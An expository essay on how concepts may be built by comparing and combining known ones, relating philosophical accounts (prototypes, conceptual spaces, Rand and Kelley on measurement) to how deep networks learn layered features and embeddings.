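# How new concepts are built from known ones, and what a deep network learns when it learns a concept

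## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A concept is a reusable representation that a person, an animal or perhaps a machine uses to sort things and think about them. Someone who has the concept of a bird can class an unfamiliar animal as a bird, expect it to lay eggs, and argue about whether a penguin is a good example. Where concepts come from is an old question in philosophy and a newer one in psychology and computer science. One answer is that a new concept gets its meaning when the learner compares it with concepts already learned and combines them. It also holds that deep networks, the many-layered programs behind most current artificial intelligence, come to recognise higher-level concepts in the same way, by building them from lower-level ones.

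Suppose someone who has never come across a yuzu hears that it is a sour citrus fruit the size of a mandarin. The listener already has the concepts SOUR, CITRUS and FRUIT (writers on the subject put the names of concepts in capitals). Combining them is an example of composition, which means forming a complex concept whose content depends on its parts and how they fit together. The mandarin serves as an anchor, a known standard against which the listener can place the new fruit in one respect, its size. Placing a new item by its likeness to known standards, or its distance from them, is called "measurement" in this context. The listener can now look for yuzus on a market stall and will expect peel and juice, but can still mistake a small round lemon for one, because it fits the same description. The description also leaves out the smell.

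Few people would deny that some concepts are built this way, but it is disputable whether nearly all are. Not every concept can be, because a learner who builds concepts from earlier ones must have acquired the earliest in some other way. A concept that does not consist of other concepts is called a primitive concept. The ambitious version of the claim is that a learner can build all other concepts from a small number of primitives by comparison and composition. Traditional empiricists such as David Hume held a similar view. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, describe it as the view that all concepts derive from sensations, which the mind copies and then assembles by general-purpose rules such as association.

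### Concepts, words and thoughts

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. Some identify the concept CAT with an ability, such as being able to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them. Others take it to be an abstract object, roughly the meaning that different people grasp when they understand the same word. According to Margolis and Laurence, the default position in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, items inside the thinker that stand for things outside. In their example, Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, so she concludes that Dave is taller than Ben. If her beliefs have parts, such as DAVE and TALLER, the same parts recur across beliefs, which helps explain how the first two beliefs lead to the third. It also helps explain how people can think an unlimited number of thoughts with a limited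 stock of concepts.

The two-part claim fits this view best, since building requires parts. But one objection to the view applies directly to machines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that it may make sense to describe a chess program as thinking that it should get its queen out early, even though its programmers know that it contains no representation with that content. A description that predicts what a system will do can be good even if it matches no item inside the system.

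Concepts are also distinct from words. Many have no single word. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, give the example of BLACK CAT, and argue that most of the reasons for calling BLACK and CAT concepts apply equally to the combination. They consider a representation of a complete thought, such as that the cat is black, too big to be a concept. A person can have a concept without knowing the word for it, as when someone eats yuzu in a restaurant and never catches the name. Someone who has only seen "yuzu" on a menu knows the word but has hardly any concept of the fruit. Animals may have concepts without language. Birds of some species hide food in thousands of places, and experiments with one such species found that the birds retrieve the more perishable items first. Margolis and Laurence count this as evidence that the birds have concepts for types of food and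 for locations, though philosophers who tie concepts closely to reasoning or to language would not call the birds' representations concepts.

A concept is different from a person's beliefs about the things it picks out. A yuzu grower and the listener in the example can both think about yuzus, and disagree about them, although the grower knows far more. They could hardly share the concept of a yuzu if every difference in belief made a difference in concept.

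### What a representation is about, and what carries it

The content of a representation is what it is about, and its vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries that content. On a printed page, the vehicle of the word "yuzu" is a pattern of ink and the content is a fruit. In a brain the vehicle would be some pattern of activity among nerve cells, and in a network some pattern of numbers. A vehicle need not have the properties it represents, so the ink is not sour. Vehicle and content are easier to confuse in networks. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers who study the inner workings of networks use the word "feature" both for an internal component, such as a single unit, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. In the second sense, which is more useful here,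 a feature is a property that a network represents internally and can use to compute its output.

In the literature, Laurence and Margolis find two models of what it means to build one concept "from" others. On the containment model, the simpler concepts are literally parts of the complex one, so nobody can think DROPPED THE ACCORDION without thinking ACCORDION. On the inferential model, RED may have a structure that involves COLOR, yet a person can think about something red without thinking COLOR, as long as they are ready to infer that a red thing is coloured. The containment model implies that SOUR and CITRUS come to mind, in some form, every time the listener thinks YUZU, while the inferential model implies only that the listener would draw those conclusions if the occasion arose. The inferential model is probably the better fit for someone who has cooked with yuzus for twenty years,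 whichever model fit when they first learned the concept.

### Five accounts of what a concept consists of

The oldest account treats a concept as a definition, a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. BACHELOR, for example, consists of UNMARRIED and MAN. Convincing definitions have proved hard to find, and experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch in the 1970s supported an alternative, the prototype. A prototype is a set of properties that members of a category tend to have, and a thing belongs to the category if it has enough of them. This account fits the finding that people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and agree more quickly that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is. On exemplar accounts, people remember individual members of a category rather than a summary of them. A person who remembers particular spoons, one metal and one wooden,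 classes a new object as a spoon if it is similar enough to them.

Similarity seems to be the wrong test for some judgements. Most adults and even children say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. Such answers favour the theory account, on which a concept gets its content from its place in a body of explanatory beliefs, much as a scientific term gets its meaning from its place in a theory. Atomism is the most radical of the five accounts. Atomists hold that the concepts behind ordinary single words have no internal structure, and that each gets its content from a connection to the world.

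The first part of the claim fits some of these accounts better than others. If concepts are definitions, a person can learn a new one by assembling its parts. Prototype and exemplar accounts fit the idea of learning by comparison, since both treat classification as a judgement of likeness. An atomist can agree that the sentence about the mandarin helped the listener acquire the concept YUZU, but still deny that SOUR or MANDARIN is part of it. Laurence and Margolis favour a mixture, in which a concept is an atom with links to several kinds of structure. On this view, comparison and composition could explain much of how people use a concept, while something else determines what it is about.

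### How a deep network turns an input into layers of numbers

A deep network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) gave what became the standard account, in a review article for the journal *Nature*. A photograph enters the network as an array of pixel values. A first layer of simple units then works on those values. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed function:

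z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and then y = f(z).

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and y is the unit's output. The most popular choice of f in 2015 was the rectified linear unit, f(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces a score for each category, such as "house" or "car".

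Such arithmetic can combine things. Suppose that one unit gives 1 when there is a horizontal edge at a certain spot in the picture and 0 otherwise, and that a second unit does the same for a vertical edge. A unit in the next layer adds the two numbers and subtracts 1.5. When both edges are present, the result is 0.5, and the unit passes it on. With only one edge the result is −0.5, and with neither it is −1.5. The function turns both of these into 0. The third unit is therefore active only when the two edges occur together, so it crudely detects corners.

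In a real network, training sets the weights, and nobody chooses them by hand. Engineers collect a large number of labelled images, and the program compares the network's scores for an image with the scores it should have given. It then works out whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Backpropagation calculates these effects efficiently by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output layer to the input. The program repeats the procedure on one small batch of images after another until the average error stops falling. The engineers then measure performance on a test set of images not used in training. The arrangement of units normally stays fixed during training, so whatever the network has learned lies in its weights. A typical system in 2015 might have had hundreds of millions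 of them.

The layers are useful because raw pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows. LeCun and colleagues give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that resembles a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and settings may have little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may look almost identical. A program that only weighs pixel values will group the wrong pictures together. Each layer of a trained network represents the image in a new way, enlarging the differences that matter to the category and shrinking differences of pose or lighting.

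An embedding is the list of numbers by which a network represents an input, such as an image or a word. *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, explains the advantage of embeddings with the days of the week. If the embeddings for "Tuesday" and "Thursday" are very similar, they will have very similar effects on the rest of the calculation, and much of what the network has learned about one day will carry over to the other without further training. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also adjust each word's embedding to its context. Each layer compares a word's embedding with those of the other words in the passage and mixes in information from them in proportion to how well they match. The systems that the lecture describes learn by predicting missing words, so nobody has to label the text. Because nearness between embeddings can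 stand for similarity, a machine can literally measure a new concept against known ones.

### The standard picture of deep learning

LeCun and colleagues gave the best-known statement of the second part of the claim when they described an image network. Features in the first layer typically mark edges at particular places and angles, and the second layer typically detects motifs, or particular arrangements of edges. A third may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers would detect whole objects as combinations of parts. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville applied the same idea to concepts in their widely used textbook, *Deep learning*, writing that a computer can "learn complicated concepts by building them out of simpler ones". In their later lecture, Bengio and colleagues said they believe depth helps because it lets a network combine the features of one layer in many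 different ways to make more abstract features in the next.

This picture is historically important because it shaped how a generation of engineers thought about their systems, but it is weaker as evidence. The 2015 account is full of "typically" and "may", and the later one begins with "We believe". The terms also differ, since the *Nature* review describes layers in terms of features and representations, whereas the textbook uses the word "concepts". This difference matters because a detector of wheel-like shapes could be a good feature without amounting to the concept WHEEL.

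The comparison with the yuzu is also loose because "built from" can refer to the order of learning or the order of calculation. The listener had SOUR and CITRUS years before learning YUZU. Ordinary backpropagation adjusts the weights of all the layers together, so the edge detectors need not be finished before the object detectors start to form. But whenever the network processes an image, the higher layers depend on the lower ones. An older technique came closer to the human case. Around 2006, researchers revived interest in deep networks by training them one layer at a time. The first layer learned to reconstruct the input, the second learned to reconstruct the activity of the first, and so on. Engineers later found that they could skip this stage unless data were scarce.

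### Four questions to keep apart

Definitions were appealing partly because they offered a single answer to several questions. As Margolis and Laurence explain, a definition's components were supposed to account for how people acquire a concept (they assemble the components), how they sort things with it (they check the components one by one) and what it refers to (whatever satisfies them all). Without definitions, these questions may have different answers. Anyone judging the two-part claim therefore has to ask separately what fixes a concept's meaning, how a learner acquires it, what form it takes inside the learner, and how other people can tell that it is there.

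A description can be how someone learns a concept without being what gives the concept its meaning. Suppose the listener's informant was careless, and yuzus are usually a good deal bigger than mandarins. We would naturally say that the listener has a false belief about yuzus, not that the listener has been thinking all along about some other fruit that happens to fit the description. The philosopher Saul Kripke made the same point about names. If it turned out that someone else had discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic, people who know Gödel only as its discoverer would still be referring to Gödel when they use his name.

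The form of a concept is the vehicle that carries its content, such as a pattern of activity in a network, and it can also vary while the content stays the same. One network might represent the feature "vertical edge" in a single unit, and another might spread it over hundreds. We could not work out which form a network uses just from knowing how it was trained or what the feature is about.

A good score on a test set shows that a network can sort new pictures correctly, but not what it is responding to. If most of the wolves in the pictures stood on snow, a network that only detected snow would also score well. Researchers therefore look inside the network, often with a probe, a small program trained to read some property from the network's internal activity. Williams and colleagues recount a debate over using probes on language models. In 2023, two groups of researchers reported that probes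 could tell from a model's activity whether a sentence it was processing was true, and one group described this as extracting the model's internal belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that the probes generalised badly, and that information inside a system counts as a belief only if the system uses it. In response to these objections, later experimenters assembled new sets of sentences and altered the relevant activity directly to see whether the model's outputs changed to match.

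## Measuring a new concept against known ones

The listener in the yuzu example learned the size of the fruit by comparing it with a mandarin. Some writers hold that all meaning works this way, so that to grasp a concept is to have a set of measurements of it against standards one already has. *A Revised Design for an Understanding Machine* (Quillian, 1962) presents an early and unusually bold version of this view. Quillian was working on translation by computer, in which a program has to decide whether "bank" means a place for money or the edge of a river. The surrounding words that would help, such as "loan" and "currency", share only a reference to money, which their spelling and grammar don't show. Quillian wanted a notation that would make the shared element visible, as the letter C shows the carbon in the formula of every compound that contains it.

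### Meaning as readings on scales

Quillian's argument begins with someone counting the sevens in a list of handwritten numbers. To notice a seven, the person has to compare the marks on the page with a pattern in memory. To notice that a seven is in their own handwriting, they need a further pattern, and anyone without it will miss that piece of meaning. Quillian thought the same was true of recognising a Van Gogh or the colour orange. He considered it measuring both to read a swimming pool's temperature as 68 degrees and to notice that a swimmer's stroke is awkward, though the thermometer is a steadier standard. He concluded that human meaning is "composed entirely of measurements on mental measuring standards".

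A reading can cover a range of a scale as well as a single point. "Below freezing" covers a range of temperatures, and "yellow" covers a range on each of the scales for hue, brightness and saturation. The scheme would be useless if every meaning needed its own standard, so Quillian proposed building complex standards out of simple ones. Chemists could describe millions of substances with 102 elements, and he guessed that 50 to 100 elementary scales would be enough for every concept that language can express. He arrived at a figure of about 75 largely by going through the senses. Colour needed three scales, sound two (pitch and loudness) and taste four. He allowed 25 for touch and smell together without naming them, because nobody agreed on the dimensions of smell. More complicated entries in the machine's dictionary could refer to simpler ones. The dictionary would store the readings for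 a wheel once, and the entry for a chassis would refer to them four times.

Quillian's argument that all meaning depends on comparison proves less than it seems to. He considered the objection that some things respond directly to a stimulus, as a tuning fork does to a note of the right pitch, and replied that we can describe the fork as comparing each sound with a standard. But if a tuning fork compares, so does anything that responds to some things and not to others, and the thesis then has very little content. Quillian partly conceded this when he allowed that some meanings might fit his definition only "in a trivial manner". His conjecture that a small set of scales would be enough is more substantial, but when he published it he had coded only scattered words.

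The psychologist Charles Osgood had already looked for such scales experimentally. In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), he and his colleagues George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum asked people to rate words on seven-point scales between opposites, such as good and bad, strong and weak, or fast and slow. Many of the ratings rose and fell together. Using factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few dimensions behind many correlated scores, they traced much of the variation to three dimensions, which they called evaluation, potency and activity. Their method, the semantic differential, became a standard way to measure attitudes. It is far too coarse to be a theory of word meaning, because a lamb and a lullaby might get the same three scores. Our listener could learn from the ratings that people like yuzus, but probably not that a yuzu is a fruit.

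Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, developed a geometry that can distinguish a lamb from a lullaby. His *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) groups dimensions into domains. Hue and brightness belong to the same domain because nothing can have a hue without also having some brightness, while pitch belongs to another. A simple property such as red is a region within a domain, and Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties occupy convex regions. In a convex region, every point on the straight line between two members is also a member, so any shade between two reds is itself red. A concept such as APPLE combines regions from several domains, such as colour, shape and taste, with information about how they are related, for instance that green apples tend to be sour.

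Prototypes produce convex regions automatically. Put one typical example of each category into the space, and let every new point x belong to the category with the nearest prototype. Then x belongs with prototype p₁ rather than p₂ if

|x − p₁|² ≤ |x − p₂|².

When we multiply this out, the |x|² terms cancel, which leaves

2x·(p₂ − p₁) ≤ |p₂|² − |p₁|².

The points closer to one prototype than to another all lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the two. A concept's region lies on one side of every such boundary, so it is always convex. This construction also suggests how people could learn a concept from very few examples. A single good example of a yuzu can serve as a new prototype, and its region is made up of points that were previously classed as lemons or mandarins.

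### Leaving the measurement open

It is hard to explain how one concept can cover things that differ from one another. John Locke thought that we form the idea of a man by leaving out whatever is peculiar to Peter or to Paul and keeping what they have in common. Kelley (1984), in *A Theory of Abstraction*, objects that Peter and Paul differ in everything we can perceive about them, including their posture and speech, so Locke's procedure would leave nothing. David Hume had noticed a similar difficulty in the simplest cases. Two shades of red are alike in colour but also differ in colour, so nobody can remove the difference and keep the likeness.

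Kelley, a philosopher, took his solution from the novelist Ayn Rand. In *Cognition and Measurement* (1966), the opening chapter of her theory of concepts, published in The Objectivist, Rand defines measurement as identifying a quantitative relationship by means of a standard that serves as a unit, such as the foot for length. She also uses "unit" for any member of a group of similar things. Her main thesis is that a concept keeps a characteristic that such things share and omits their particular measurements. In a passage that Kelley quotes, a child looks at a match, a pencil and a stick, which all have length in different amounts. The child forms the concept LENGTH by keeping the attribute and leaving the amount open, on the principle that it "must exist in some quantity, but may exist in any quantity". This deals with Hume's puzzle because the two shades of red are alike in being on the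 same scale, even though they fall at different points on it.

For most concepts, the measurements can't take just any value. A table can have many shapes, but not the shape of a lamp. Kelley mentions in passing that the measurements must fall "within a certain range", which brings Rand's theory close to Gärdenfors's regions and Quillian's stretches of a scale. Anyone who accepts this qualification must also explain what limits the range, and one answer is nearness to a prototype.

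Rand's account of how a child picks out the right characteristic relies on contrast. Two tables differ from each other in shape, but each differs much more from a chair. Kelley argues that noticing differences is more basic than noticing similarities, and that people see two things as similar when they compare a small difference with a larger one. He uses this to answer a charge of circularity from Wilfrid Sellars and Jerry Fodor, who both argued that if we form concepts by noticing similarities, we must already have the concept of similarity. Kelley replies that a child can see that two tables are similar without having any concept of similarity, as an animal might.

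The theory looks weakest where differences do not seem to be quantitative. A sparrow has wings and a horse has none, and no scale of wingedness runs from one to the other. Kelley answers that the line between quality and quantity shifts with the context. Red and blue look like different qualities on their own, but beside a piece of clear glass they look like two values of one thing, colour. Flying seems to be all or nothing, but flight varies in speed, height and rate of wing-beat. He also cites Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's (1969) survey of colour words in many languages. Speakers of a language with only five basic colour terms choose the same best example of green as English speakers do, but their word for green also covers much of what English speakers call blue. They treat the difference as a matter of degree, though to an English speaker it looks like a difference in kind, and apparently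 they can tell the shades apart equally well. The finding also fits the prototype account, because adding a prototype for blue would move the boundary of green but not its centre.

This reply works well for colours and for flight, but not for every concept. Being prime, for example, is not a matter of degree, so nine does not fall short of it by some amount. A woman with a niece is an aunt, whatever the niece is like. We could give such concepts a scale with two values, as Quillian was willing to do, but "measurement" would then just mean sorting. Kelley himself disclaims the view that all qualities ultimately reduce to a few basic dimensions.

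### Known things as standards

A learner may not need scales if it can compare new things with familiar ones. Shimon Edelman, who studies vision, proposed in the 1990s that the brain represents an unfamiliar shape by its similarities to a modest number of shapes it already knows. Each known shape has its own detector, and the strengths of the detectors' responses together describe the new shape. Edelman summed up the idea in the title of a 1998 paper, "Representation is representation of similarities". On his view, it is enough that similar shapes produce similar responses, and nothing in the brain has to look like the shape itself.

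A small calculation shows how much three comparisons can do. Suppose that fruit vary only in size and sourness, and that a map of the possibilities has three known fruits on it, at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3). These are our anchors. Someone who has eaten a yuzu says that, overall, it is 5 units away from the first fruit, 3 from the second and 4 from the third. If the yuzu is at (x, y), then

x² + y² = 25, (x − 4)² + y² = 9, and x² + (y − 3)² = 16.

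Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 8x − 16 = 16, so x = 4. Subtracting the third from the first gives 6y − 9 = 9, so y = 3. The yuzu is at (4, 3), which gives its size and sourness even though our informant mentioned neither. Two anchors would not have been enough, because (4, −3) is also 5 units from the first and 3 from the second.

Suppose the yuzu has a scent unlike that of any known fruit, which puts it 12 units off the map. By Pythagoras, the distances become √(25 + 144) = 13, √(9 + 144) ≈ 12.37 and √(16 + 144) ≈ 12.65. The same subtractions put the yuzu above or below the point (4, 3). But a fruit on the map at that point would be 5 units from the first anchor, and the yuzu is 13 units away, so it must be √(169 − 25) = 12 units off the map. The listener can therefore discover from comparisons alone that the map lacks a dimension, and how far the yuzu lies along it.

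The distances do not determine whether the yuzu is above or below the map, or whether the 12 units between them come from one missing dimension or two. Most importantly, the three numbers do not describe scent. A listener who had never smelled anything could not work out the missing quality from them, so a learner must first acquire a new dimension in some other way.

### Words and networks

In the 1950s the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar surroundings. On this distributional account the anchors are other words, and a reading is a count of how often the new word occurs near each of them. Suppose that in some collection of texts "lemon" occurs 8 times near "juice", 6 times near "peel" and never near "engine", while the counts for "yuzu" are 4, 3 and 0. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between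 the two lists, treated as vectors. To find it, we multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths: (8 × 4 + 6 × 3 + 0 × 0) / (10 × 5) = 1. This is the highest possible value, so the words count as perfectly alike even though "yuzu" is half as common. Word2Vec, a well-known program from the 2010s, learns embeddings by predicting which words occur together instead of just counting them, but it uses the same evidence. A well-known weakness of this evidence is that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also occur in similar surroundings.

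The separate numbers in an embedding are not yet readings against a standard, because the standard changes every time someone trains a network. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, trained one small network several times on the same pictures of handwritten digits, with different random starting weights. The pictures landed in different places each time, although the distances between them stayed approximately the same, as if someone had turned the whole map round. A coordinate of 0.7 in one network therefore means nothing in another. The researchers proposed to describe each item by its similarities to a fixed set of anchors instead:

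r(x) = (sim(x, a₁), …, sim(x, aₙ)).

Here x is the embedding of the item, a₁ to aₙ are the embeddings of the n anchors, and sim is the cosine. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling the whole space leaves every cosine unchanged, so two networks whose embeddings differ only in those ways will produce the same list for the same item. Shifting the whole space changes the cosines, but networks commonly include steps that keep the space centred.

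They tried this on two sets of English word embeddings, one from Word2Vec and one from a program named FastText, trained on different texts. The two sets had about 20,000 words in common, and 300 of these, picked at random, served as anchors. Before the conversion, the average cosine between a word's embedding in one set and its embedding in the other was 0.01. Afterwards it was 0.86, and the closest match for a word in the other set was usually the word itself. The sets agreed less well on which words were near each other. On a scale where 1 means that a word has the same ten nearest neighbours in both sets, the average score was between 0.34 and 0.39. This is probably the best evidence from machines for the measuring view, because similarities to 300 known words were enough to pick out most of the others even though the original coordinates had almost nothing in common.

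The method requires what *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes as a correspondence between the data in the two spaces. Someone has to know which anchors in the two spaces stand for the same word. The anchors also limit what the list can express. In the fruit example, adding the scent would reduce the yuzu's cosine with the anchor at (4, 0) from 4/5 to 4/13, and its cosine with the anchor at (0, 3) from 3/5 to 3/13. Both shrink by the same factor, so the list would show only that the yuzu had become less similar to both anchors. Whether similarities can place a new item among the anchors is a separate question from whether they could ever settle what the anchors themselves are about.

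### New categories from a handful of pictures

People often describe an unfamiliar animal by comparing it to familiar ones. A platypus, for example, looks a bit like a duck, a beaver and a sea otter. Rule and Riesenhuber used this example in *Leveraging Prior Concept Learning Improves Generalization From Few Examples* (2021) to introduce an experiment on whether such comparisons help a machine to learn. They trained GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier, on about 2.4 million photographs in 2,000 categories. Its top-ranked category was correct for 44.9 per cent of the held-back photographs, and the correct category was among its top five for 73 per cent.

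Rule and Riesenhuber then chose 100 categories that the network had not learned, such as car wheel, and recorded how it responded to pictures of them. The last step before the network's final decision produces 2,000 scores, one for each known category. A car wheel might score fairly high as a bicycle wheel or a wheelchair, and low as a fence or a bugle. For each new category, they trained a simple classifier to recognise it from these scores. They also trained classifiers on the activity of three earlier layers, the last of which produced 4,096 numbers per picture. Each classifier learned from 1 to 64 pictures of the new category and an equal number of pictures of other things. They used 20 random selections of pictures for each category and each number of examples, which made 14,000 classifiers per layer.

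The known categories helped most when examples were scarce. With 2 to 32 pictures of the new category, the classifiers that used the 2,000 scores did better than those that used the layer just below, which did better than those that used earlier layers. At 64 pictures the advantage had almost gone, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. With one picture of the new category and one counterexample, the classifiers generally performed poorly.

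The network computes the 2,000 scores from the layers below them, so the scores cannot contain any information about a picture that those layers lack. They help because the network, while learning the 2,000 categories, learned which combinations of features tend to matter. A classifier with only two examples benefits greatly from not having to learn this again, while one with 64 examples can manage without the help. Part of the benefit may also come from the scores being a shorter list, since a classifier with fewer numbers to weigh is less likely to weigh them wrongly. Many of the new categories also had close relatives among the old ones. Rule and Riesenhuber regarded this as central to the experiment, but it means the result is little evidence of how well the method would work for a category that resembles nothing familiar.

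Later work fits the general pattern. The review *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes a test in which a classifier must tell apart two kinds of animal that are new to a network, such as coatis and numbats, after one or a few examples of each. Classifiers do this very well when they use a network trained on other categories, but badly when they use raw pixels or a network with random weights. An abstract from World Wide for a talk on the same subject reports that verbal descriptions were enough to tell apart pictures of new concepts without any example pictures, which is close to what the listener does with the yuzu.

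Brains and networks may differ, however, in how they make new concepts easy to tell apart. The pictures of one concept form a cloud of points in a similarity space, and a learner can separate two new concepts more easily if their clouds have certain shapes and positions. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, compared these clouds in brain scans and deep networks. Some areas of visual cortex supported more accurate classification than others because the centres of the clouds lay further apart there. In most layers of the networks, accuracy varied instead with the number of dimensions over which the clouds spread.

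### Which likenesses count

In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman disputed an assumption we have made so far, that two items have a definite degree of similarity. He argued that we say almost nothing by calling two things similar unless we add in what respect, because any two things have countless properties in common. A yuzu and a lawnmower, for example, both weigh less than a ton. *Controlled Semantic Cognition*, a paper on how the brain stores concepts, gives the example of a pear, which is more like a lightbulb than like an orange if we go by shape alone. Measurement needs a common dimension, as Rand acknowledged when she wrote that nobody could form a concept by trying to distinguish long objects from green ones. The learner has to choose which dimension to use.

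Comparing things with a good example does not settle which of them belong together. Goodman pointed out that several things can each resemble the same example in different respects, and so form no sensible group. Kelley connects this problem with patients with brain damage whom the neurologist Kurt Goldstein had studied. When Goldstein asked one of them to find skeins of yarn that belonged together, the man began by picking out bright ones, then switched to another attribute without noticing.

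Counterexamples can narrow down what defines a new category. Suppose a learner sees one member, a cat-shaped, woolly, striped thing. If the category requires one or more of these attributes, there are 2³ − 1 = 7 possible definitions. The learner then finds out that a bird-shaped, woolly, striped thing does not belong. This rules out WOOLLY, STRIPED, and WOOLLY AND STRIPED, and the four remaining definitions all include the cat shape. Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, built a test of this kind for programs that handle both pictures and text. The title refers to W. V. Quine's story of a linguist who hears the word "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and cannot be sure what it means. In the main version of the test, a single shape, texture or pattern defines the category, and counterexamples eliminate the other two attributes.

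Overall similarity was a poor guide. Ogata and colleagues had three image programs accept a new picture if it was closer to the positive example than, on average, to the counterexamples. The programs scored about 0.61, against 0.5 for guessing. They did reasonably well when the category depended on shape (0.70 to 0.75) but scored barely above chance when it depended on pattern (about 0.54). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.90 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra 0.89 when instructions told them to look for one attribute and named the three types. The instructions helped even these two models substantially. Most of the smaller models stayed close to chance with the same instructions.

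A defender of similarity spaces can accept all this and say that the relevant respects appear in the measurements as weights. The distance between x and y becomes

d(x, y)² = w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ)²,

where a large weight stretches a dimension and a weight of zero removes it. Gärdenfors allows the weights to change with the context, so that shape can matter more when we are packing fruit and taste more when we are cooking it. There is some evidence that adjustments of this general sort are realistic. Kondapaneni et al. (2022), in *Visual Knowledge Tracing*, describe earlier work in which simple linear transformations, which can stretch, shrink and mix dimensions, were enough to make an image classifier's features predict people's similarity judgements. This seems to be the right answer to Goodman, at a price. The cook's purpose sets the weights, and the purpose is not itself one of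 the readings.

Amos Tversky, a psychologist, raised a more technical difficulty in 1977. The distance from A to B is always the same as the distance from B to A, but people's judgements of similarity do not behave like that. In his experiments they judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. He suggested that people compare sets of features, according to the formula

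s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A).

A and B are the sets of features of the two things, and f measures how much a set of features matters. Shared features make the things more similar, and features that only one of them has make them less similar. If people concentrate on the thing they are asking about, α will be larger than β. Suppose someone can think of 3 features of the less familiar country and 10 of the more familiar one, of which 2 are shared, and each feature counts as 1. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of the less familiar country to the more familiar one is 2 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. In the other direction it is 2 − 4 − 0.1 = −2.1.

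One reply is that people use different weights for the two questions, so the same map can yield a different distance each way. That may well be true, but a theory that allows new weights for every comparison is hard to refute. A better reply is that measuring things against standards is already asymmetrical, so asymmetry in people's judgments hardly threatens the idea. For example, we say that a yuzu is the size of a mandarin, and only someone who had grown up with yuzus would say the reverse. Kelley separately objects that the features in Tversky's theory, such as "red" or "winged", are already abstract, so the theory cannot explain how anyone acquires them. He thinks that theories of distance have a similar weakness when they assume that a learner can tell which readings belong to the same dimension.

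A list of readings, however well weighted, also leaves out how the parts of a thing are arranged. *Few-Shot Learning of Visual Compositional Concepts through Probabilistic Schema Induction* (2025) compares models that form a prototype from a few pictures. One describes each picture as a flat list of features taken from a deep network. Another describes it as a set of objects with relations between them, and matches the pictures part by part. The second model did better on concepts that depend on relations, and its learning looked more like people's. We could have expected this from Quillian's comparison with chemistry. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both have the formula C₂H₆O, but their atoms connect in a different order, so one is the alcohol in wine and the other is a gas. Quillian provided symbols for arranging the readings within a single word's entry, but he said the rules for combining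 words into phrases were outside the scope of his paper. He was sure that people must have such rules, since they understand sentences they have never seen before.

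## Combining known concepts into new ones

People's ability to understand phrases they have never met is the best evidence that they combine concepts. Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, describes an experiment in which people had to imagine things such as a fruit that is also a kind of furniture, which hardly anyone has had to think about. One participant proposed a banana couch, and added that growers would have to make the banana very large and slow to ripen. The participants can't have learned the meaning of the phrase as a unit, so they must have worked it out from the meanings of the words.

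We can form 20 × 10 × 20 = 4,000 sentences like "John loves Mary" from just 20 names and 10 verbs such as "loves" and "hates". Putting "Bill thinks that" in front of them, with any of the 20 names in place of "Bill", gives another 80,000, and we can repeat this step as often as we like. Nobody could learn so many sentences one at a time. The usual explanation of how we understand them is the principle of compositionality. In the version that Hampton and Jönsson discuss in *Typicality and Compositionality*, the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together. The principle also explains why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" understands "Mary loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this point to argue against neural networks.

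This argument is strong for phrases and sentences, but it does not show that the concepts behind single words, such as LOVE or YUZU, consist of simpler ones. Fodor, its best-known defender, was also an atomist.

### Why so few definitions succeed

The classical theory makes the stronger claim that most single-word concepts are combinations too, because they are definitions. If the theory were right, combining concepts would be easy. Hampton and Jönsson give the example of a bachelor doctor. If a bachelor is an unmarried adult human male, and a doctor is someone with a medical degree who practises medicine, then a bachelor doctor is anyone who meets all six conditions. But it is hard to find enough concepts with definitions to support the theory.

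Many philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. Margolis and Laurence retell a later one. Henry turns on his television to watch the Wimbledon final and sees McEnroe beat Connors. The cameras have failed and he is watching a recording of last year's final, but McEnroe is beating Connors again in this year's match. Henry's belief that McEnroe is this year's champion is true, and he has good reason for it, yet few people would say that he knows it. Ordinary concepts are also hard to define. Ludwig Wittgenstein tried several definitions of a game and found exceptions to all of them. Even defining BACHELOR as "unmarried man" is doubtful, because the definition would include the Pope.

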